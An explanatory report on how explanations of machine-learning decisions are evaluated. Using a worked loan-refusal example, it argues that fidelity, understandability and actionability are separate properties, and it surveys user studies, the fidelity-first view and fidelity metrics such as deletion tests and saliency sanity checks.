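# Fidelity, understandability and actionability: why one good property of an AI explanation does not guarantee another

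## Explanations of a model's decision and how they are judged

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to show people how and why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. A model is a function that takes a list of features, such as a loan applicant's income and debts, and returns an output, such as "approve" or "refuse". Molnar, in *Terminology*, calls the output a prediction, meaning the model's estimate of a target, the quantity it learned to predict from past cases. For a lender, the target might be whether a borrower repays, and the prediction determines whether the applicant gets a loan.

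Some models, such as a points system with six entries or a decision tree with a few branches, are short enough to read and serve as their own explanation. A neural network may perform millions of multiplications for a single prediction, which nobody can follow, so researchers build a separate account of the model after training, called a post-hoc explanation. Many methods do this without examining the model's internals. They change the inputs, record how the outputs change, and summarise the result, as Molnar's *Methods Overview* (2025) describes. This report is mostly about local explanations, which concern one prediction, rather than global ones, which concern the model's behaviour in general.

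Explanations are useful partly because a bad model can still do well on tests. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. Their explanations showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which had nothing to do with either subject but appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost always atheist ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that explanations are not needed for systems such as postal-code sorting, where errors have minor consequences or people already trust the system after long use. They think explanations are needed when people cannot fully specify what they want from a system. For instance, a lender may want its model to be fair but be unable to define fairness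 completely.

### A refused loan, explained four ways

Suppose a lender's model approves applicants who have either an income of at least 40 and debt of at most 10 (both in thousands), or an account they have held for at least 15 years. The model refuses someone with an income of 36, debt of 8 and a 3-year-old account, and the applicant sees only the refusal. This rule is short enough that we can check every explanation against it, though a real lender would hardly need XAI for a rule this short.

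Some kinds of explanation compare the applicant with other people, so suppose also that the lender has four earlier cases on file.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Account age (years) | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5 | 4 | approve |
| B | 30 | 6 | 20 | approve |
| C | 45 | 14 | 2 | refuse |
| D | 32 | 12 | 6 | refuse |
| New applicant | 36 | 8 | 3 | refuse |

**Feature attribution** gives each feature a score for its contribution to the output. The best-known version is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The calculation starts from a base value, the average output when nothing is known about the applicant. Counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, the four earlier cases give a base value of 0.5. Now put the new applicant's income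 of 36 into all four files. Only B still gets approval, so the average falls to 0.25, and income has contributed −0.25. But the order matters. If the new applicant's debt of 8 goes in first, the average rises to 0.75, because C no longer owes too much, and adding the income then pulls it down by 0.5. The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

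Here M is the number of features, S runs over the sets of features that leave out feature i, and v(S) is the average output once the features in S have taken the new applicant's values. (Swapping values between files assumes that the features are independent, a common approximation.) For the refused applicant, the scores are −0.375 for income, −0.25 for account age and +0.125 for debt. Added to the base value of 0.5, they give 0, the refusal. So income counted most against the applicant, and the low debt counted in favour. The thresholds of 40, 10 and 15 do not appear in the scores. The scores also depend on the comparison group. If the comparison is with applicant A alone, income scores −1 and the other two features score 0.

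A **counterfactual explanation** states a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their example is a loan refused at an income of £30,000 that the lender would have granted at £45,000. For the applicant here, the explanation would read: "If your income had been 40, the model would have approved your application." An account age of 15 years would also have led to approval, but no reduction in debt would have. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change that alters the result, but whether 4 thousand in income is a smaller change than 12 years of waiting depends on how distance is measured. They suggest that several different counterfactuals will often help more than the closest one alone.

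**Nearest-example explanation** justifies the output by pointing to a similar case. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, compares it to a doctor citing case studies to support a treatment. File D, also a refusal, is the closest by straight-line distance. The reader has to work out how the two cases are alike and could easily get it wrong, because D owed more than the limit and the new applicant does not. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, describe the same difficulty with two red, round objects, where a person notices their colour but the model compares their shape. They also point out that a neighbour with a different prediction is confusing. For example, a distance that ignored income would select A, whom the model approved, to explain a refusal. For this reason, some methods measure the distance between the model's internal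 representations of two cases, so that they select cases the model treats as similar.

A **simple surrogate model** imitates the original, either everywhere or in the neighbourhood of one case. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, generates variations on the case, runs the original model on each, gives more weight to the variations closest to the case, and fits a simple model to the results. Formally it picks the surrogate g that minimises

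L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, πₓ defines the neighbourhood of the case x, L measures how badly g imitates f there, and Ω is the complexity of g. Around the refused applicant a good surrogate would be "approve if income is at least 40 and debt is at most 10". It matches the model for everyone with an account younger than 15 years and fails for B. An even shorter rule, "approve if debt is at most 10", agrees with the model on all four files and gets the new applicant wrong.

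These kinds of explanation overlap. LIME usually fits a linear model with a few features, so the reader sees a list of weights that looks just like a feature attribution. Molnar classifies LIME as an attribution method, while Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, group it with surrogate models.

### Five properties and their many names

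All four explanations of the refused loan are accurate in some respect, and they would be useful to different people. Describing how they differ requires names for the properties a good explanation should have, which the literature calls desiderata. Researchers do not use these names consistently. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) uses an appendix to tabulate the competing definitions of just two terms, "interpretability" and "explainability".

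*Fidelity* is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) calls it faithfulness, and other writers call it correctness. Markus and colleagues divide it into soundness, meaning that what the explanation contains is true of the model, and completeness, meaning that it contains enough to compute the output. The counterfactual about an income of 40 is sound, because the model would approve the application at that income, but it is incomplete, because it doesn't reveal the debt limit. Fidelity depends on whether the explanation matches the model, not on whether the model is right about the world. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) describes a cancer classifier whose explanation highlights the name of the hospital printed on the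 scan. If the classifier used the name, the explanation is accurate even though the classifier shouldn't rely on that feature.

*Understandability* is how easily the intended reader can grasp the explanation itself. It is also called interpretability, comprehensibility or intelligibility, and Markus and colleagues see no practical reason to distinguish these terms. Understandability varies with the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues expect that a machine-learning practitioner can read a small Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilistic dependencies), while a layperson would prefer a few weighted features. Dasgupta and colleagues set the property aside because it depends on the quirks of human cognition and is therefore hard to make precise. In the loan case, most people would understand the counterfactual on first reading, but a score of −0.375 means little to someone who doesn't know what a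 base value is.

*Understanding* is what readers can show they know about the model, for example by predicting its outputs. It differs from the feeling of having understood. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, measured both. The study asked 400 French adults to imagine that an algorithm had refused them credit, and gave each of four groups of 100 a different explanation or none. Participants first rated statements such as "You understand the loan algorithm" from 1 to 7, and then took a quiz. A transparent points system earned a higher rating than Shapley scores (4.9 against 4.45), yet the Shapley group averaged more correct answers to the two quiz questions on understanding (1.52 against 1.36). The paper tests each group only against the group without an explanation, so these differences between the points and Shapley groups are suggestive at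 most. The quiz also asked whether particular features had counted for or against the applicant, which is what a Shapley display lists. John-Mathews treats the ability to predict what the algorithm would do with a different application separately, as generalizability, but under the definition here it is part of understanding.

*Actionability* is whether an explanation lets its readers take an action that achieves their purpose. When that purpose is to reverse an unfavourable decision, actionability is usually called recourse. *The Perils of Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that full-time work would have brought approval, takes a full-time job and applies again. John-Mathews separates features that a person can adjust, such as the length of the loan, from features that nobody can adjust, such as age. Other readers have other purposes. An explanation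 that leads an engineer to a fault in the model, for example, is actionable for that engineer.

*Trust calibration* means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this appropriate reliance. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, say a good explanation should provide three things: understanding, awareness of the model's uncertainty, and trust calibration. "Right" here refers to the outcome, so if the refused applicant would have repaid, a well-calibrated loan officer overrules the model even if the explanation describes the lender's rule exactly. Increasing trust is therefore not the aim, and Gilpin and colleagues warn of systems that become trusted without being trustworthy.

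Which property matters most depends on who is reading. Developers need fidelity most, because they cannot repair a model using a misleading explanation of it, and they can accept explanations that are technical and partial. If the lender's developers wanted to know why a customer with heavy debts got a loan, the counterfactual about income would not help them find the 15-year clause. A loan officer, like the doctors Gilpin and colleagues discuss, has to decide case by case whether to accept the model's output. This requires trust calibration and explanations in lending terms rather than machine learning terms. Wachter and colleagues name three aims for the person decided about, which are to understand why the decision was made, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what would have to change for a better result (actionability). Contesting a decision makes fidelity important too,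 because an objection to a reason the model never used is easy to dismiss.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in 2017 that researchers mostly judged explanations by the principle "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed sorting evaluations into three levels based on how close each comes to real use.

*Functionally-grounded evaluation* involves no people. A computer scores the explanation on a proxy, a formal quantity that stands in for quality. A typical proxy is sparsity, which gives an explanation a better score the fewer features or conditions it contains. The surrogate "approve if income is at least 40 and debt is at most 10" has two conditions and the lender's full rule has three, so the surrogate scores better. A computer can also score fidelity, for instance as the share of cases on which surrogate and model agree, which is three of the four files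 for this surrogate. Such scores cost little to produce, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks something people need.

In *human-grounded evaluation*, people, often laypeople, do a simplified version of the real task. The standard measure is forward simulation, in which participants receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For example, suppose another applicant has an income of 42, debt of 12 and a 3-year-old account. A participant who had seen only the counterfactual, with its income of 40, might well predict approval, while one who had seen the surrogate would notice the debt and correctly predict refusal.

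*Application-grounded evaluation* tests an explanation with the people who will use it, on the task it is meant for. Loan officers, for example, would decide actual applications with the model's advice and its explanations, and researchers would measure how good their decisions were, such as by counting how many of the model's errors they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other people help with the same task. They consider this level of evaluation the strongest evidence of success, because it directly tests the system's purpose, but also the most expensive, because experts' time is scarce and the experiments are hard to design. Markus and colleagues add that the results of any study with people depend on who took part, so they want good computed scores for a first comparison. For explanations by example, in which they include counterfactuals,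 they found no such scores.

Doshi-Velez and Kim left open how the levels connect. They asked which proxies suit which real applications, and what a simplified task must retain for its results to carry over to the real one.

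## The view that explanation quality is several separate properties

On the pluralist view, an explanation has several properties that an evaluator has to check one at a time, and nobody can say how good it is overall. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) point to explanations that have one merit and little else, such as one that is faithful to a flawed model, or one that stays the same for similar inputs but tells its reader nothing. Gilpin and colleagues want explanations to carry a "nutrition label" with separate scores for interpretability, accuracy, elaborateness and faithfulness, so that readers can decide whether to trust them.

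The main practical argument for separate scores is that a useless explanation can easily do well on any one of them. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of computed metrics for explanations, describes two cases. A heatmap that highlights an entire image omits nothing that mattered to the model, and an explanation that names the same concept for every input is short and perfectly stable. Neither shows how the model works, but the first would get top marks for completeness and the second for stability. Separate scores also help developers decide what to fix. A developer can reword an explanation that people misread, but needs a different method if the explanation misdescribes the model.

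### Three meanings of "separate"

Calling two properties separate can mean that neither implies the other, that they are uncorrelated in practice, or that improving one worsens the other. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

One faithful explanation that is hard to understand is enough to show that fidelity does not imply understandability. A single exception disproves the claim that every faithful explanation is understandable, even if such exceptions are rare and this one was invented for the purpose. The example must, however, actually be both faithful and hard to understand.

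Two properties can be correlated even if neither guarantees the other. Tall people are heavier on average, although being tall does not imply being heavy, and faithful explanations might likewise usually be easy to understand. To show that the two properties are uncorrelated, researchers would have to take a representative sample of the explanations people actually encounter and score each on both properties, precisely enough to rule out any correlation large enough to matter. Their result would hold only for the kinds of methods, models and readers they had sampled.

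Evidence of a trade-off between two properties would be an experiment in which improving one makes the other worse while the model, the reader and the task stay fixed. A proof that no explanation can have both properties in full would also be evidence. A trade-off implies a negative correlation among the best available explanations, so it is not an extreme case of being uncorrelated. Among careless explanations, the same two properties may well improve together.

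### Counterexamples from the loan model

The lender's full rule (an income of at least 40 and debt of at most 10, or an account at least 15 years old) is perfectly faithful, but it is harder to read than the shorter explanations because the reader has to notice that an old account overrides the other two limits. Most adults could still understand it. If the lender printed the same rule as a table, with one row for every combination of income from 0 to 99, debt from 0 to 49 and account age from 0 to 49, the table would have 250,000 rows. Every row would be true, but nobody could take them all in, so fidelity does not imply understandability.

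If the refusal letter gives the reason as "insufficient stability", the applicant will understand it at once and probably think of job changes. The model has no such feature, so the letter is unfaithful even though it is readable.

"The model would have approved you with an account 15 years old" is a true and clear explanation, but an applicant who needs a loan this year can't act on it. Their account is 3 years old, so they would have to wait 12 years.

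An explanation can be actionable without giving the reader an understanding of the model. "Raise your income to 40" tells the applicant what to do, and it works as long as the debt stays at or below 10. A reader who took it for the lender's whole rule would correctly predict the model's decisions on applicants A and D in the lender's files, but not on B, whom the model approved on an income of 30, or C, whom it refused on an income of 45.

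Some implications between these properties do hold. If the lender tells the applicant to raise their income to 38 and they do exactly that, the model refuses them again, because the threshold is 40. Let f be the model and x′ the applicant's file after they follow the advice. As long as the lender keeps the model and follows its output, the advice works only if f(x′) = approve, which is also the condition for the counterfactual "at x′ the model would approve" to be true. Reliable recourse therefore requires fidelity at x′, but not elsewhere. "You need an income of 45" also misstates the threshold, yet this applicant, with a debt of only 8, would get the loan by following it. The harm is that they would earn 5 thousand more than they needed to, or give up if they could only reach 42.

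The loan model also has a real trade-off between fidelity and brevity. Its output depends on three features, and a rule with two conditions can mention at most two of them, so no rule that short matches the model for every applicant. But this trade-off limits only explanations that are already as accurate as their length allows. Replacing "insufficient stability" with "your income is below 40 and your account is less than 15 years old" adds a few words and makes the explanation true and more informative.

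### Lists of desiderata

Several papers list the separate properties that make up explanation quality. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, gathered twelve from the literature and gave each a name beginning with "Co". Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, also list twelve. Dembinsky and colleagues list seven because they include only properties that a computer can score without human participants.

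| What the property concerns | Nauta and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth to the model | correctness, completeness | fidelity | faithfulness, completeness |
| Similar explanations for similar inputs | consistency, continuity | consistency, continuity | stability |
| Length and simplicity | compactness, covariate complexity | parsimony | compactness |
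| Agreement with what the reader believes | coherence | plausibility | coherence |
| Contrast with other outcomes | contrastivity | (part of plausibility) | – |
| Clarity of presentation | composition | – | comprehensibility |
| Uncertainty and limits | confidence | – | uncertainty communication, translucence |
| Fit with the reader's needs | context, controllability | – | actionability, interactivity, personalisation |
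| New information | – | – | novelty |
| Range of use and computing cost | – | coverage, efficiency | – |

The lists divide the properties differently. Nauta and colleagues distinguish correctness, which is how true the explanation is to the model, from completeness, which includes how well it reproduces the model's outputs. The loan files show why someone might want both. The rule "Approve if debt is at most 6" matches the model's output for all four earlier cases and the new applicant, but the model has no threshold at 6 and would approve someone with an income of 50 and debt of 9. Dembinsky and colleagues accept that correctness and completeness differ in principle but merge them because they are hard to evaluate in isolation.

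All three lists separate an explanation's faithfulness to the model from its agreement with the reader's beliefs. Nauta and colleagues justify this separation by pointing out that when an explanation looks odd, either the explanation method is faulty or the model reasons oddly, and a person looking at the explanation cannot tell which.

None of these lists includes understanding or trust calibration. Liao and colleagues deliberately leave out the outcomes of using an explanation, such as better decisions, whereas Wang and Yin's three desiderata are mostly such outcomes.

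The compilers of the lists chose seven or twelve properties by judgement rather than deriving the number from measurements. Liao and colleagues say that their criteria are not all independent. They expect compactness and comprehensibility to be correlated, and they name pairs that may trade off, including completeness with compactness and stability with faithfulness. Stability and faithfulness conflict in the loan model. It would still refuse the rejected applicant at an income of 39.9 but approve them at 40, so a faithful explanation has to change abruptly between two nearly identical people. The conflict might never arise with a model whose output changed gradually.

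Few researchers have collected the data needed to test such expectations. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. A third offered only individual examples as evidence, and most of those that measured explanation quality covered just one or two of the twelve properties.

Liao and colleagues asked 35 XAI experts and 32 crowd workers with investment experience to rate the importance of their twelve criteria, from 1 to 5, for several tasks. Completeness averaged 4.28 for auditing a model but only 3.45 for finding out what a model can do, while comprehensibility averaged 3.60 and 4.24 for the same tasks. Faithfulness had the highest average over all tasks, and Dembinsky and colleagues likewise call fidelity the foundation of evaluation. A fixed formula for overall quality is hard to defend given these differences, because weights that suited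 an auditor would not suit a new user. However, the ratings only measure opinions about importance, not how often real explanations have one property but lack another.

Gilpin and colleagues recommend high faithfulness for developers and regulators, medium for users, and low for the people a decision affects, who mainly need confidence in it. The low level is questionable because those people include the applicant whom the lender told to raise their income to 38.

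### What a null result shows

Evidence about correlations and effects comes largely from user studies, many of which found no significant effect. A significance test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect. If that probability, p, is above 0.05, researchers usually call the result non-significant. The data are then compatible with no effect, but they may be just as compatible with a sizeable one. This depends on the study's power, which is the probability that it would detect an effect of a given size.

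Liao and colleagues tested whether the experts' average ratings differed between five applications, including lending and medical diagnosis. They found no significant difference (p = 0.371) and pooled the data. But each expert rated only one application, so there were about seven experts per application, and a test on groups that small can reliably detect only a very large difference.

To show that an effect is absent or too small to matter, researchers can use an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the smallest difference they would care about, and run two one-sided tests to see whether they can rule out a difference above the margin and one equally far below zero. If they can rule out both, the true difference is probably inside the margin.

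Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran both kinds of test in one experiment. Their 189 participants practised choosing the best ages for imaginary people to claim US Social Security benefits, and then took a test without help. A third of them practised without explanations. Another third got "placebic" explanations, which sound like reasons but contain nothing new, for instance that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money. The rest got informative ones, for instance that this person should claim later because they will live long and the monthly payments will be higher. (Shymanski and colleagues call these "actionable", by which they mean that the explanation gives new information about the model.)

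On the test, the informative group missed the best age by 2.52 years on average and the placebic group by 3.05, a significant difference (p = 0.0025). The two groups' satisfaction with the AI agent that gave the explanations was equivalent to within half a point on a seven-point scale (p = 0.048), though the same data would not have shown equivalence to within 0.4 points. When participants rated how much the explanations had helped them, the researchers could show neither a difference (p = 0.091) nor equivalence (p = 0.416). The experiment therefore leaves open whether people find empty explanations as helpful as informative ones, and the lack of a significant difference does not show that they do.

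### Do readers perceive a single quality?

One objection to this view is that readers seem to perceive just one quality. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), 167 people each rated 12 of 85 counterfactual explanations of a model's predictions about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They answered whether the prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

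The answers moved together. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of questions, was 0.88. In its standardised form,

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

where k is the number of questions and r̄ is the average correlation between two of them. With five questions, an alpha of 0.88 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.6. The researchers also ran a principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of the answers that captures the most variation. The best sum captured 74.1%, compared with about 20% for five unrelated questions. Liedeker and colleagues therefore averaged the five answers into one score.

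These correlations could arise because explanations that are good in one respect really are good in the others, or because of a halo effect, in which people form a general impression and answer every specific question from it. The question about accuracy is a reason to suspect a halo effect, because it concerns the model's prediction, and a wrong prediction can have a clear explanation. If the answers to that question rose and fell with the rest, as averaging them assumes, a general impression is the more likely cause.

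*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) reports even stronger correlations. 166 people compared two explanations of why a system had classified a product review as fake or genuine. One highlighted words in the review and the other gave written reasons. Their preferences on understandability and on satisfaction correlated at about 0.99, which the paper describes as consistent with a halo effect. Only mental effort correlated weakly with the other qualities, at between 0.21 and 0.35. This suggests people can rate a quality separately when they perceive it as separate. However, the effort questions were also the only ones where agreeing meant rating the explanation worse, and this alone can weaken correlations.

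Questionnaire design may contribute too. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) included questions about understandability, sufficiency of detail, completeness, usefulness, accuracy and trustworthiness in the pool for a single satisfaction scale. People who build such a scale want the answers to its questions to agree. Liedeker and colleagues took their five dimensions from established scales of satisfaction and trust.

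An experiment can distinguish between the two accounts by changing one property of an explanation and comparing people's ratings with another measure. The Social Security experiment comes close to this. Placebic explanations led to worse test results than informative ones, but satisfaction with the agent was equivalent. This is hard to explain if explanation quality is a single property.

The objection does succeed against the common practice of reporting that a new method raised people's ratings of understandability, trust and satisfaction, because those ratings probably measure one improvement three times. But the loan counterexamples do not depend on ratings, and none of Liedeker and colleagues' five questions tested whether participants could predict the model's outputs or whether the explanation was faithful.

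They mainly wanted to find out whether computed metrics could replace ratings. They calculated seven metrics for each counterfactual, such as how many features it changed and how far it was from real cases. Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating. This score is higher when the altered case lies closer to real cases of its new class than to those of any other class. Its correlation was 0.307, which accounts for about 9% of the variation, and the other six correlations were all below 0.1 in size. The researchers then tried all 127 combinations of the metrics in five kinds of predictive model. Even the best kind of model did worse, on average, than guessing the mean rating every time.

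This is also largely a null result. Liedeker and colleagues calculate that with 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, they had 80% power only for correlations of at least 0.50. A true correlation of 0.30 would have reached significance only about a third of the time. Pooling the datasets increases power but can hide real relationships. For example, the diversity metric, which measures how unrelated the changed features are, correlated negatively with the ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity. The study is good evidence against a metric that could replace human ratings everywhere, but weaker links or links specific to one subject area remain possible.

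It also cannot show whether people rate faithful explanations more highly than unfaithful ones, because participants saw only counterfactuals whose stated change altered the model's output.

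## The view that fidelity comes first

Some researchers accept that explanations have several separate properties but deny that these are equally important. In their view, an explanation that misdescribes a model is not an explanation of that model, however clear or useful it seems. Dembinsky and colleagues argue that an explanation that didn't have to be correct and complete could be entirely arbitrary. They therefore rank fidelity first in a rough order of importance. Consistency and continuity come next, because readers can't rely on an explanation that changes when nothing in the model has changed. Brevity and agreement with readers' expectations come after that, because they make an explanation easier to absorb whether or not it is true. Dembinsky and colleagues allow that some applications may need a different order.

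### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, want researchers to stop confusing faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. If developers train a program to explain a classifier's decisions, and the training examples are reasons that people wrote, the program will learn to produce the kind of reasons people give, whatever the classifier did. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give this judge, who will take it for the model's reasoning and act on it.

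They conclude that people's opinions of an explanation should play no part in measuring its fidelity. Anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject scoring explanations against the reasons a person would give, because a model's mistakes need faithful explanations too. Nor do they accept inferring fidelity from how well people perform a task with the explanation.

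Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, measured how far fluency and fidelity can diverge. They trained three programs to play the survival game Crafter with different preferences, such as finding diamonds or not attacking monsters, and had a large language model explain the programs' moves in 41 situations. A second language model turned each explanation into five predictions of what the program would do if the situation changed. The researchers tested the predictions by making each change and running the program. When a plain language model wrote the explanations, only 14% of the predictions came true on average, although the explanations scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency (also rated by a language model). A dashboard of standard XAI outputs scored 0.26 for fluency, and 20% of the predictions based on it came true.

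Having the language model reflect on its own draft gave 18%. Testing the draft's claims on the program itself, and removing or rewriting those that failed, gave 46%. These percentages are useful only for comparing methods, because each explanation generates its own predictions, and one with little content may generate easier ones.

### Models that people can read directly

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, goes further and argues that for decisions such as bail and parole, developers should build models that are interpretable by design instead of explaining models that nobody can read. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate model, a second model that approximates the original. If the surrogate were perfect, nobody would need the original, so any explanation of this kind must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original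 in 90% of cases, readers may have no way to tell which 10% it gets wrong.

An explanation can match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin describes a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate that used race could match most of the outputs, but it would attribute black defendants' predicted arrests to their race, which the model does not use. Rudin argues that the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts. ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

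Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must make worse predictions, at least for data with meaningful features. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. A model with only three rules predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The two models had similar rates of true and false positives on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, where algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance more by reading its models to find faults in the data and then correcting them than by changing algorithms.

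Rudin suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which whoever deploys the black box must prove that no such model exists. That requirement would probably keep black boxes out of almost all high-stakes decisions.

The argument that explanations must be wrong applies to surrogates meant to cover every case. It does not apply to the counterfactual about an income of 40, which is incomplete but entirely true of the lender's model. Rudin objects to counterfactuals on other grounds, including that they don't help a decision-maker combine the model's output with information the model lacks.

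Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "interpretable by design" is a claim that needs testing. Researchers considered attention weights, which show how strongly a neural network weights each word, inherently interpretable until later studies cast doubt on whether the weights reflected what drove the output. Jacovi and Goldberg also think any simplified account of a model will fail on some inputs. They want researchers to measure degrees of fidelity and find the kinds of input for which a method is faithful enough, instead of rejecting it over a single counterexample. This partly answers Rudin's point about the unreliable 10%. The surrogate that keeps only the lender's income and debt limits goes wrong only for old accounts, so the refused applicant can rely on it.

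### Four ways to score fidelity

Dembinsky and colleagues identified 41 groups of computed metrics. Of these, 18 measure fidelity directly and another three measure it in part. Four approaches show how such metrics work.

*Surrogate agreement*, the share of cases in which the surrogate and the model give the same output, depends on which cases the tester includes. The surrogate with the income and debt limits matches the model on three of the lender's four files, but it would score 100% if the lender left out older accounts. A surrogate can also score high while relying on different features from the model, as in Rudin's example. Some researchers therefore compute feature attributions for both and check whether the same features rank highest.

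*Deletion tests* check whether an explanation ranks features faithfully. The tester removes the feature the explanation ranks highest, then the next, and records how the model's output changes. If the ranking is faithful, the model's score for its original output should fall quickly. Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the tester has to replace each removed feature with something else.

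The refused applicant has an income of 36, debt of 8 and a 3-year-old account. We can substitute the values from each of the four earlier files in turn and count how often the model still refuses. By the Shapley scores, income counted most towards the refusal, then account age, while debt counted against refusal. The table compares this ranking with its reverse.

| Features deleted | Refusals when income goes first, then account age, then debt | Refusals when debt goes first, then account age, then income |
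|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| one | 0.5 | 1 |
| two | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| all three | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Deleting income halves the refusals because two of the substituted incomes, 50 and 45, are high enough for approval with a debt of 8. Deleting debt last brings some refusals back, because the applicant's low debt had been in their favour. A common summary is the average fall in support over all the steps:

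(1/(L + 1)) × Σ [ s(x) − s(x without its top k features) ], for k = 0 to L

Here L is the number of deletions and s is the support for the original output, in this case the share of refusals. The Shapley ranking scores (0 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.5)/4 = 0.4375, and the reverse ranking scores 0.1875.

An *insertion test* starts with the top features replaced and restores them one at a time, to show whether they are sufficient for the output rather than whether the output depended on them, which deletion shows. With all three features replaced, the model's refusal rate is 0.5. Restoring the applicant's income raises it to 0.75, and restoring the account age as well raises it to 1, so these two features are enough to produce the refusal.

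Both tests depend on the replacement values, just as Shapley scores depend on the comparison group. If the replacement values came only from applicant A, replacing income would reverse the refusal and replacing account age would do nothing, while applicant B's values would have the opposite effect. A deletion test can also miss an important feature if another feature carries the same information. And replacing part of a photograph with grey may create a kind of image that wasn't in the network's training data, so the output might change for that reason alone. Some researchers retrain the model without the deleted features to avoid this, but then they are testing a different model.

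*Planted ground truth* means testing explanations where the right answer is known. Researchers might generate pictures whose label depends only on one shape, or explain a model simple enough to read. They then measure the overlap between the features in the explanation and those that mattered, often as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The applicant was refused because of income and account age, so an explanation naming income and debt scores 1/3.

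A model may not use a pattern planted in its data, because it may rely on another cue instead. Dembinsky and colleagues found 119 papers that introduced tests of this kind, but 69 of them took their "truth" from human annotations, such as the part of an image that people considered relevant. Those tests measure plausibility, so a faithful explanation would do badly on them if the model relied on features people consider irrelevant.

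*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the *randomisation check*. Saliency maps are heatmaps of the pixels that mattered to an image classifier. The researchers made a map for a trained network, replaced the weights in its top layer with random numbers, and made the map again. They continued down through the layers until they had erased everything the network had learned, comparing each map with the original. A map that stays the same throughout cannot depend on what the network learned. In a second check, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

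Maps made from plain gradients, which measure how much changing each pixel would change the network's score, passed both checks, as did a method called GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, and their maps barely changed even when every layer was random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a trained model. With some other methods, a bird remained recognisable in the map after the researchers randomised several layers, although the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones. People who judged these maps by eye could easily have thought the maps explained a working network.

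Passing the check is weak evidence of fidelity, because a map of noise computed from the weights would also change when the weights did. Failing it may also be weaker evidence against fidelity than it seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that results depend on the images and the task. Its experiments used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed in these experiments, highlighting the object that determined the label and producing visibly different maps for a random network.

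### When fidelity scores disagree

These scores can contradict one another even when they are calculated correctly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this for three established criteria in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. *Infidelity* is the average squared error when an attribution is used to predict how much the model's score will fall as features change. *Sufficiency* is how far the model's score falls when only the explanation's top features remain. *Comprehensiveness* is how far it falls when those features are removed.

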